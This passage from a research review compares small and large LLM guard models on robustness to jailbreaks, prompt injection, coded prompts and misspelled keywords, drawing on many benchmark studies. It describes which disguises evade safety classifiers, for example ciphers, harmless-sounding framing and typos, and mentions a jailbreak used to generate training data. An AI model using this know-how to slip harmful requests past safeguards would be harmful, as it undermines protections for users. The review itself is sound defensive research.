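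The slope of a line shows how quickly the computation needed for an attack grows as the defender trains more. If the slope is s, doubling the defender's computation multiplies the computation the attacker needs by 2^s. With a slope of 1, the attacker must also double their computation to stay at 2%. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much, and the defender has to quadruple the training to double the computation the attacker needs.

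The slopes were below 1 at every size, so attackers gain ground when both sides double their compute. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training. They only measure how the balance changes as compute grows, so the starting levels matter too. A defender also does adversarial training only once, while the attacker in this plot needs more compute for each input.

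The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, meaning that attacks on them took more compute even when less compute went into defence. The study's forecast is that if this trend continues as models grow, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model will eventually take more compute than defending it. If correct, this forecast counts against small guard models, which would not benefit from the shift.

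There are reasons to be cautious about the forecast, which extrapolates from classifiers of at most 12 billion parameters on fairly simple tasks. Every step of these attacks also runs the target model, so a larger target takes more compute to attack even if it is no harder to deceive. Someone who rewords a prompt by hand and sends it to a company's chatbot doesn't supply that compute, because the company runs the guard. However, the researchers note that more efficient ways of producing attacks for training could improve the slopes for defenders.

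### Later tests on models that score text

The retrieval models used in search engines provide a partial check on these results. They score how well a document matches a query, and an attacker may plant or alter documents so that they score higher. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained such models with 0.5 to 87 million parameters. The relation between size and robustness to attack was noisy under ordinary training, but robustness improved smoothly with size after adversarial training. The Pythia classifiers showed a similar pattern, though the retrieval models are much smaller and the attacks are different.

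Larger retrieval models were also more resistant to attack. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) compared three models from the Qwen3 family. On the HotpotQA question set, planted documents succeeded 25.1% of the time against the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11.0% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter model. The trend was less regular in some other settings.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compares enlarging a model with other defences, including adversarial training. For the same loss of ordinary performance, enlarging the model reduced errors under attack the most, but made it more expensive to run. The paper's scaling laws come from a linear model, and it describes one of its tests on real text features as a stress test rather than a validation.

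### Size and refusal in chat models

Much of the other evidence on size concerns chat models, which are supposed to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues ran one such test, in which they attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with GCG. Robustness rose steadily with size, unlike in most of their classification tasks. They attribute this to the chat models' earlier safety training, since larger models learn more from each example.

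Other studies found a weak relation between size and robustness, or none. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters against 12 kinds of attack. The rank correlation between size and average attack success was negligible, at +0.11. For two of the attacks it was +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models tended to do worse. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.64, which favours larger models but could easily be due to chance with so few models (p = 0.12). In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), attacks on seven models with 8 to 120 billion parameters succeeded between 52.9% and 63.9% of the time, with no trend by size.

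The clearest evidence in favour of size comes from Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, which put harmful requests inside published jailbreak templates. Success rates fell steeply within the Qwen2.5 family. But small models also gave many muddled replies that neither refused nor clearly complied, and the automatic judge may have counted some of these as successful jailbreaks. Pal's harshest check subtracts all of them, with the following results for Qwen2.5:

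| Parameters | Attack success rate | Muddled replies | Success rate after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| 7 billion | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| 72 billion | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |

After the subtraction, the two smaller models are almost equal and only the largest stands out. This would help explain why Wang and colleagues saw no overall trend below 5 billion parameters. Size may not account for the whole difference, because Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and used the large ones through online services. Size also did not predict robustness well across model families. Attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time against Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 41.0% of the time against Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion.

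How much a larger model helps also depends on the type of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) gave attackers up to ten attempts against Qwen2.5 chat models. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters cut GCG's success rate from 99% to 73%, but simple templates, which take far less compute, only fell from 99% to 94%. For jailbreaks written by another language model, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

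### Why refusing and classifying are different problems

A chat model can resist a jailbreak because it recognises the harmful request, or because it does not understand the prompt well enough to answer. Wang and colleagues found that many small models resisted for the second reason. Under two of the attacks, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model never gave a harmful answer, while the 1-billion-parameter version gave one 87% and 93% of the time. The model families that best resisted complicated attacks also gave the least relevant replies to them.

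The same lack of understanding is a weakness in a guard. If an attacker disguises a request so well that a small model cannot tell what it means, a small chat model gives a useless answer and the attack fails. A small guard, however, may label the prompt harmless and pass it to a much larger chat model, which can work out the meaning and answer. The operator could set the guard to flag whatever it cannot interpret, but this would raise the false-positive rate. The resistance of small chat models is therefore poor evidence that small guards are robust. Similarly, a large chat model that is jailbroken because it understands the prompt might still make a good guard.

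Attack success is also harder to measure for chat models than for classifiers, because a person or another model has to judge whether each reply is harmful. Niloy and Rahaman first used a judge that searched for standard refusal phrases, and measured an attack success rate of 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate fell to 18.4% when they used a language model to assess the content of each reply, partly because the first judge had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In Pal's study, the automatic judge agreed least with a person on the models with the highest attack success rates. Most of those models were small, so judging errors can distort a comparison of sizes.

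Some guards fall between the two cases because they are language models that follow a written policy to generate a verdict. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested language models that follow instructions to rank documents, using attacks that hid competing instructions in those documents. Larger models were usually easier to manipulate, although in one setting the smallest Qwen3 model did worst, with attacks succeeding 99.9% of the time. Guards of this kind could have the same weakness. Making them larger might then help them recognise disguised requests but also make them more likely to follow instructions hidden in those requests.

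## Compact guard models that match large ones on benchmarks

Several published guards with fewer than 500 million parameters score within two points of the best guards with 7 billion or more on standard harm benchmarks. When developers train one guard at several sizes, the 0.6-billion-parameter version usually trails the 8-billion-parameter version by less than three points on ordinary English text. These results are the strongest evidence for small guards, but the tests are static, and a guard can pass some of them largely by recognising dangerous words.

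Most of these comparisons use F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 100 here. It depends on the guard's threshold, so two guards with the same F1 can have quite different false-positive rates.

### HarmAug: a student with 435 million parameters

Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher, and DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-encoding model with 435 million, as the student. Their labelled data came from a set called WildGuardMix. Its harmful requests were not varied enough, and a student trained only on them did poorly on new kinds of request. HarmAug is their method for generating more:

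1. A language model with 2 billion parameters writes 100,000 harmful requests. Such models usually refuse, so the researchers used a jailbreak, which raised the success rate from 13% to 97%.
2. A second model writes a refusal to each request, and a third writes a harmful answer. The student also sees each request with no answer, so that it learns to judge prompts alone.
3. The teacher labels all three versions as harmful or harmless.
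4. The student trains on the generated and the original examples together, using the distillation formula with λ = 0.5.

The student did best when trained on the teacher's yes-or-no verdicts instead of its probabilities, so the final method is distillation only in a loose sense. The table gives averages over four benchmarks. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision at every level of recall, so it does not depend on a threshold.

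| Guard | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74.8 | not available |
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8 billion | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| Aegis-Guard | 7 billion | 70.4 | 78.9 |
| Student without generated requests | 435 million | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| Student with HarmAug | 435 million | 73.6 | 83.6 |
| Smaller student with HarmAug | 184 million | 70.9 | 80.9 |
| Smaller student with HarmAug | 142 million | 67.8 | 79.5 |
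| Smallest student with HarmAug | 71 million | 64.4 | 75.9 |

The student scored higher than its teacher on both measures, but it was helped by training on WildGuardMix, whose test portion is one of the four benchmarks. Even when trained without the generated requests, it had a higher F1 than the teacher. WildGuard, a large guard trained on the same set, still had the highest F1 of all.

Size clearly helped in the last four rows, which compare models of different sizes under the same recipe. The smallest student trailed the largest by an average of 9 points of F1, but the gap was 4 points on HarmBench (a set built for red-teaming) and 20 on ToxicChat (prompts from real chatbot users). The type of model mattered too. A student with 494 million parameters built on a small chat model scored 69.1, below the DeBERTa student with 184 million.

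The 435-million-parameter student took 43 microseconds per token, a quarter of the teacher's time. It used 12% of the teacher's memory and 0.6% of its arithmetic operations. Running the student on the WildGuardMix test cost $0.022, about a quarter of the teacher's cost.

Lee and colleagues also tried both guards on known jailbreaks. Both detected prompts from GCG and three other published attacks well, but those attacks were designed to deceive chat models, not these guards. Both failed on CipherChat, a set of harmful requests and answers written in a character code, with an AUPRC below 50. The researchers then fine-tuned both for 200 steps on CipherChat's 25 examples, mixed with ordinary ones. The student's AUPRC rose above 90 on CipherChat and stayed above 80 on WildGuardMix. The teacher took twice as long to train and still struggled.

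This is good evidence that a small guard is quick to update, but weaker evidence that the student understood the code, because the only coded examples Lee and colleagues describe are harmful. The student may have learned to flag text simply because it is coded.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model to write prompts that would lead a chat model to give answers the student guard rated as harmful. They then had the teacher rate the results. The student's average rating was 0.83 and the teacher's was 0.82. When two older hate-speech classifiers with 110 and 125 million parameters replaced the student, they gave ratings of 0.84 to prompts that the teacher rated at 0.00. The prompts triggered false alarms in the older classifiers but few in the student. Lee and colleagues did not search for harmful prompts that the student would miss, which is the error an attacker wants.

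### GLiGuard and the average behind its near-tie

Large guards usually generate their verdict token by token. GLiGuard, Zaratiana and colleagues' 0.3-billion-parameter guard, takes the possible labels as part of its input and scores them all in one pass. It classifies the text as safe or unsafe and identifies which of 14 kinds of harm it contains, if any, then flags the text if either result indicates harm.

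On prompts, GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7, against 89.4 for the best guard, PolyGuard, which has 7 billion parameters. On answers it came within 1.4 points of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, but the two guards differed widely on the individual benchmarks:

| Answers from | GLiGuard (0.3 billion) | Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.0 | 87.2 | +3.8 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.5 | 70.5 | +14.0 |
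| BeaverTails | 81.1 | 86.6 | −5.5 |
| XSTest | 74.3 | 92.1 | −17.8 |
| Average | 82.7 | 84.1 | −1.4 |

Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard would trail by 6.5 points, and its 14-point lead on SafeRLHF is doubtful. The Qwen3Guard scores are identical to those in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which gives 70.5 on SafeRLHF. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from another Alibaba team, reports 90.9 for the same model, so the two teams must have used different versions of the test or scored it differently. If Zaratiana and colleagues' version also differed from the one behind the 70.5, some or all of GLiGuard's lead may be an artefact.

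GLiGuard's worst result, on XSTest, is informative because that benchmark includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

GLiGuard is faster than Qwen3Guard mostly because it does not generate text; its smaller size matters little. On a text of 64 tokens, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426, or 16.6 times as long. At 1,024 tokens the ratio fell to 6.6. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 421 milliseconds on the short text, almost as long as the larger version. ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters but took only 85 milliseconds on that text, because its verdict is a single word.

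### One developer, several sizes

According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that catalogues guards, the first Llama Guard was trained on about 14,000 examples in 2023 and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million in 2026. A small new guard may beat a large old one only because it had more training data, so it is fairer to compare guards of different sizes within one developer's family.

Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, all trained on the same 1.19 million examples. Its makers give these F1 scores:

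| Test | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts, seven benchmarks | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers, seven benchmarks | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts, three benchmarks | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| RTP-LX prompts in English | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| RTP-LX prompts in 30 less-resourced or smaller languages | 72.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The averages in the first three rows overstate how well models of every size perform, because they use whichever of Qwen3Guard's two modes did better on each benchmark. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", which counts as harmful in strict mode and harmless in loose mode. In strict mode alone, the gap between the smallest and largest models on English prompts is 1.5 points instead of 1.9.

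The last two rows come from one multilingual benchmark, RTP-LX. The smallest model trails the largest by 1.9 points in English and by 11.7 in the 30 other languages, for which the developers had little training data. Extra capacity seems to matter most where a guard has had little training data, and an average over English benchmarks doesn't show this.

YuFeng-XGuard tests the suspicion about compact guards more directly, because it reports scores on jailbreak collections separately. Its 0.6-billion-parameter model is distilled from the 8-billion-parameter one. The paper also tests Qwen3Guard on the same collections.

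| Guard | Ordinary prompts | Attack prompts | Ordinary answers | Answers to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6 billion | 82.5 | 97.2 | 84.8 | 79.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 82.8 | 97.6 | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard strict, 0.6 billion | 75.6 | 92.0 | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3Guard strict, 8 billion | 77.7 | 93.7 | 83.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3Guard loose, 0.6 billion | 76.2 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
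| Qwen3Guard loose, 8 billion | 78.1 | 78.6 | 82.6 | 62.1 |

On prompts, the small models fall little or no further behind the large ones under attack, contrary to the suspicion. The gap goes from 0.3 to 0.4 points for YuFeng-XGuard and from 2.1 to 1.7 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. In loose mode, the small Qwen3Guard scores higher than the large one on attack prompts. On answers, the gap widens a little for YuFeng-XGuard and for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Mode matters far more than size, and changing it moves the large Qwen3Guard's score on attack prompts by 15 points.

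These are the most favourable figures for small guards, but the attack prompts were fixed in advance and were not entirely new to YuFeng-XGuard. One of the three collections belongs to S-Eval, a benchmark family whose data formed a key part of the guard's training set, and another comes from Alibaba, the guard's developer.

UniGuard tests a different kind of novelty. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, started from the smallest Qwen3Guard and retrained it on 1,000 cases. They presented each case in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions, and trained the guard to represent the same case similarly in every format. They then tested it on three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or rules. When they repeated the procedure with larger models, F1 hardly changed:

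| Benchmark | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 66.4 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a rule to enforce) | 64.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| DynaBench (conversations with a rule to enforce) | 74.9 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Retraining made a far larger difference. On ATBench, the original Qwen3Guard models scored 9.8 (0.6 billion parameters) and 8.3 (4 billion), and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) scored 7.3. These guards do well on ordinary prompts but failed almost completely on a new format, and the larger ones did no better. Pham and colleagues conclude that generalising to new formats depends more on how the training data is structured than on model size alone.

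A specialised guard with 4 billion parameters scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench, more than 20 points above UniGuard at any size, so the small UniGuard model had not reached the limit of what is possible. A thousand cases may be too few for the larger models to show an advantage.

### LEG inside and outside its training data

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) present LEG, a guard model that classifies a prompt and marks the words that explain the verdict. They trained LEG at three sizes on each of three datasets separately, then tested every version on all three to compare model sizes on familiar and unfamiliar data. The table gives F1 for the smallest and largest models.

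| Trained on | Tested on | 22 million | 304 million | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 84.2 | 87.5 | 3.4 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 69.7 | 79.0 | 9.3 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 56.6 | 70.0 | 13.4 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 83.3 | 87.7 | 4.4 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 0.0 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 47.6 | 61.7 | 14.1 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 57.8 | 78.6 | 20.8 |
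| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 2.8 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 63.3 | 67.5 | 4.2 |

When trained on AEGIS2.0, the smallest model performs almost as well as the largest on that dataset but much worse on others. A developer who tested only on AEGIS2.0 would miss most of the difference.

The other training sets fit this pattern less well. Models trained on WildGuardMix show no gap on AEGIS2.0, perhaps partly because about a tenth of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts use nearly the same words as a prompt in the WildGuardMix training data, the largest such overlap between any two of the datasets. Models trained on ToxicChat show the reverse pattern, with the largest gap on familiar data. The threshold for flagging a prompt may partly explain this. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat prompts are harmful, and LEG's middle version, with 86 million parameters, flagged too many harmless ones. Choosing its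 threshold on separate data raised its F1 from 67 to 75.

The largest LEG also had mixed results against large guards. Compared with an 8-billion-parameter guard trained on AEGIS2.0, it scored 0.7 points higher on that dataset and 3.1 points lower on WildGuardMix. Compared with WildGuard, it scored 1.2 points lower on WildGuardMix, which both models had trained on, and 0.3 points lower on AEGIS2.0.

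### Fixed attacks, but no attacker

All these guards were tested on some adversarial prompts. Islam and Surdeanu say that AEGIS2.0 includes jailbreak attempts and that WildGuardMix mixes adversarial and natural prompts. HarmBench contains material from red-teaming.

| Guard | Tests with adversarial material | Type of test | Did its developers attack the guard itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmAug | HarmBench, WildGuardMix, known jailbreaks, CipherChat | Static | Only by searching for false alarms |
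| GLiGuard | HarmBench, WildGuardMix, AEGIS2.0 | Static | No |
| Qwen3Guard | HarmBench, WildGuardMix, AEGIS2.0 | Static | No |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Three jailbreak collections, WildGuardMix, AEGIS2.0 | Static | No |
| UniGuard | WildGuardMix, AEGIS2.0 | Static | No |
| LEG | WildGuardMix, AEGIS2.0 | Static | No |

A high score on these sets shows that a guard recognises attacks that were already in circulation. None of the developers ran an adaptive attack to get harmful prompts past their guard. The results therefore show only that small guards nearly match large ones in clean accuracy and in recognising old attacks.

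### An easy task or easy benchmarks?

Compact guard models may nearly match large ones because detecting harm is easy. Many harmful requests are explicit, and recognising them may take much less capacity than answering them. The small performance gaps between model sizes in the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard families fit this explanation, as does UniGuard's similar performance across sizes.

The other explanation is that models can get the right answers from surface wording. Islam and Surdeanu's test of LEG's explanations provides some evidence for this. They hid the three words in each prompt that LEG had marked as unsafe with the most confidence, then classified the prompt again. When the training and test prompts both came from AEGIS2.0, F1 fell from 87.8 to 37.8 for the version with 304 million parameters and from 86.5 to 40.4 for the version with 86 million. On WildGuardMix, both versions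 lost only about 10 points.

This means that a few words determine most verdicts on AEGIS2.0, and a small model can learn which words those are. It does not prove that LEG processes text superficially. A request to build a bomb is no longer clearly harmful without the word "bomb", so a careful reader would change the verdict too.

GLiGuard's mistakes suggest more clearly that it relies on surface wording. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected a sample and found that the guard reacted to words such as "punish" and "charge" in innocent sentences. It flagged "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" as a crime. It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Many other apparent mistakes came from doubtful labels in the benchmarks. Such labels may themselves bring guards' scores closer together, since even a perfect guard would lose points when a label is wrong.

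Developers have tried to prevent this kind of shortcut. Qwen3Guard's training data includes pairs of similar sentences, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake. Such a pair teaches the guard that "make" is harmless, but the guard can still classify both requests by the last word alone. Islam and Surdeanu report that LEG handles harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words well, which is evidence against the simplest form of the wording explanation.

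The two explanations imply different results on new prompts. If the task is easy, a compact guard should keep its score when the wording changes, catching a harmful request inside a story and allowing a harmless sentence about burning something down. If the benchmark's wording reveals the answers, the guard should miss harmful requests that sound harmless and flag harmless ones that sound harmful, even if it scored well on the benchmark.

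Neither prediction implies that a large guard would do better. Hiding three words hurt the larger LEG as much as the smaller one on AEGIS2.0, and the untrained 4- and 8-billion-parameter guards failed as badly on agent logs as the 0.6-billion-parameter one. If large guards rely on the same words as small ones, both will lose accuracy on new prompts and still score about the same. The large guard will do better only if it has also learned something about meaning that the small one has not. Qwen3Guard's results in 30 less common languages suggest that this can happen, but its results on fixed English jailbreaks give little sign of it.

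## Guard models tested on new and altered prompts

Developers' own benchmarks don't show whether a guard model recognises harm or only the wording of familiar test prompts. Independent researchers have tested this with new prompts, altered prompts and attacks that adapt to their target. Several guards, including some with 7 or 8 billion parameters, do well on public prompts but miss most harmful new ones. One evaluation found that smaller guards beat larger ones, but that result depends heavily on how the test counted mistakes, and a later benchmark found the opposite.

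### Ten guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts. The 1,300 public prompts came from the standard benchmark JailbreakBench, two collections of known jailbreaks and a set of ordinary conversations. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Most of these put a request in a plausible setting, such as academic research or a company's security check, and avoid openly dangerous words.

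Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, had the best overall accuracy at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a loss of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, with 5 billion parameters, lost the least, falling 6.5 points (6.3 in one of the paper's charts) from 56.2% to 49.7%.

With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about ±8 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/145) = 0.081). Qwen3Guard's loss is seven times that. Granite's loss is smaller than the margin, so its true loss could be zero or twice the measured figure. The margin accounts only for chance, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

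The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts. By the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, so it scores better on the public set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young reports accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately for the whole test, which is enough to estimate each guard's recall on each set. Qwen3Guard, for example, got 49 of the new prompts right. At most ten of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones. The table shows the results of this calculation for the nine guards for which Young gives both scores.

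| Guard | Accuracy lost on new prompts (points) | Recall on public prompts | Recall on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
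| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harm, catching nine in ten harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point loss comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

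Granite Guardian 3.2 maintained its recall, but few operators would want it on these results. It got 34% of the harmless prompts wrong. Young also found that it answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its replies. Young reports that it flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so more than a third of its replies to them apparently contained no readable verdict.

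Some labels are also debatable. The prompts a guard was supposed to refuse include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, but a guard trained on a different policy could reasonably pass both prompts. Part of the lost recall may reflect a disagreement about policy.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, but says the test cannot prove it. Many public prompts are openly harmful and most of the new ones are not, so a guard that had memorised nothing could show the same drop. A cleaner test of memorisation would use new prompts that are as openly harmful as the public ones.

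### Whether the smaller guard really wins

In two model families, the smaller guard had higher overall accuracy. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, while ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion and 54.7% with 9 billion. The margin of error on all 1,445 prompts is about 2.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Young suggests that small models overfit less.

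The scoring can explain much of the difference for Llama Guard 3. Because 935 of the prompts are harmful, a guard that flagged everything would score 64.7%, higher than seven of the ten guards, including all four in these two families. On the new prompts, the same guard would score 93.1%, while the best real guard scored 51.0%. Overall accuracy in this test therefore favors guards that flag more. The last column of the next table weights harmful and harmless prompts equally.

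| Guard | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on harmful prompts | Accuracy on harmless prompts | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 59.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 69.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 64.1% |

With equal weights, the small Llama Guard's lead shrinks from 11.5 points to 1.3. Young ran the guards in their default configurations and did not match their thresholds, so the two versions had very different false-positive rates, roughly 36% and 3%.

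For a rough comparison at the same false-positive rate, suppose the larger Llama Guard also flagged a random 34% of the prompts it now passes. Its false-positive rate would rise to 36%, like the small one's, and its recall would rise from 21.8% to 48.5%, still nine points below the small guard's 57.6%. Lowering the larger guard's threshold should work better than random flagging, because it adds the most suspicious prompts first. The published figures don't show whether that would be enough to match the small guard's recall.

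ShieldGemma is a fairer comparison because its two versions had similar false-positive rates, 5.7% and 4.1%. The smaller version still caught 12.7 percentage points more of the harmful prompts. However, its overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% when Young changed only the instructions placed around each prompt, a check Young did not run on the larger version. Given that 20.7-point range, the 7.7-point difference in accuracy between the two versions is weak evidence that the smaller one is better. The smaller version also lost its lead on the new prompts, where it got 40 right and the larger one got 43.

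### The reversal in TRACE

*TRACE* tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, in which the harmful requests use ten attack strategies. It also tested the guards on reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer, and reported results separately for prompts that hide a request in a simple code. The table gives F1 for the smallest and largest guard in each family.

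| Family and sizes | All prompts | Reasoning traces | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 and 8 billion | 48.4 → 73.1 | 52.9 → 63.1 | 37.1 → 55.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 and 9 billion | 49.4 → 60.5 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 47.3 → 47.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 and 8 billion | 85.5 → 88.4 | 71.8 → 75.7 | 2.4 → 43.5 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 and 8 billion | 83.5 → 91.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 | 2.3 → 4.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6 and 8 billion | 88.2 → 88.3 | 76.6 → 84.3 | 46.0 → 48.4 |

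The larger guard did better on prompts in all five families, including the two in which Young found the opposite. For Llama Guard 3, the small version led by 11.5 points in Young's study, but the large version led by 25 points in this one. Neither study matched thresholds, and they used different prompts and scores, so neither result shows which of the two guards is better in general.

*TRACE* attributes guard performance to both size and the base model, the general language model a guard is built from. Guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models usually beat guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. The evidence for size is stronger because it compares guards within the same family. The evidence for the base model is less clear because the guards also differ in how much training data they had. ShieldGemma's developers trained it on 10,500 examples, while PolyGuard's used 1.91 million.

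In the three newer families (Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard), size mattered more on reasoning traces than on prompts. The two YuFeng-XGuard models scored about the same on prompts but almost eight points apart on traces. Most guards are trained on prompts and final answers, so traces differ from their training data, and the smaller guard's performance dropped more on them.

The results on encoded prompts are harder to interpret, because a high F1 need not mean that a guard has decoded the prompt. The larger Qwen3Guard scored far higher than the smallest, at 43.5, but both ShieldGemma models scored higher still, at 47.3. The two ShieldGemma models have identical scores, to two decimal places, on encoded prompts and on the traces and answers that followed them, as they would if both flagged everything. Across families, size did not predict scores well, since a 14-billion-parameter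 guard scored 0 and the smallest Llama Guard 3 scored 37.1. The large Llama Guard 3 scored higher than the small one on encoded prompts, but on the traces that followed them it scored 1.9 and the small one scored 44.6.

### Misspelled keywords

An attacker can also keep a familiar request and alter its spelling. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, using 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. The researchers put one typo in each keyword, using five different methods. They also measured how often a guard missed an unsafe prompt under at least one method, since an attacker could choose whichever one worked. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts missed.

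| Guard | No typos | Average of the five ways | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 3% | 20% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 1% | 9% | 20% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 26% | 36% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 28% | 39% | 48% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The Llama Guard 3 results fit the suspicion about compact guards. The two versions were 2 points apart on the original prompts and 24 points apart when the attacker could choose the typo. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Typos did not make either version flag more safe prompts, so the larger version's advantage does not come simply from flagging anything misspelled. But this is only one pair of guards, and their base models differ slightly. The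 8-point difference between the ShieldGemma versions could easily be due to chance.

The Granite guards missed almost no unsafe prompts at either size, but they also often flagged safe prompts with typos. The study suggests that they had learned to treat disguised keywords as unsafe regardless of what the prompt meant. A small guard that does this can look robust in a test that doesn't include altered safe prompts.

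Prompts written entirely in a cipher reliably evaded every guard, large or small. The researchers note that cleaning up the input first may help with typos, which could reduce the small guard's disadvantage without adding parameters.

### From a perfect score to zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop than Qwen3Guard's. The prompt-injection detector protectai-v2, which has 184 million parameters, had an F1 of 100 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data and an F1 of 0 on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence of memorisation.

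A detector that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions flagged almost nothing on JailbreakBench, with a recall of 0% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Memorisation could explain this result, but the task also changed. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly direct requests, such as one for a phishing email, which the detector may have no reason to flag.

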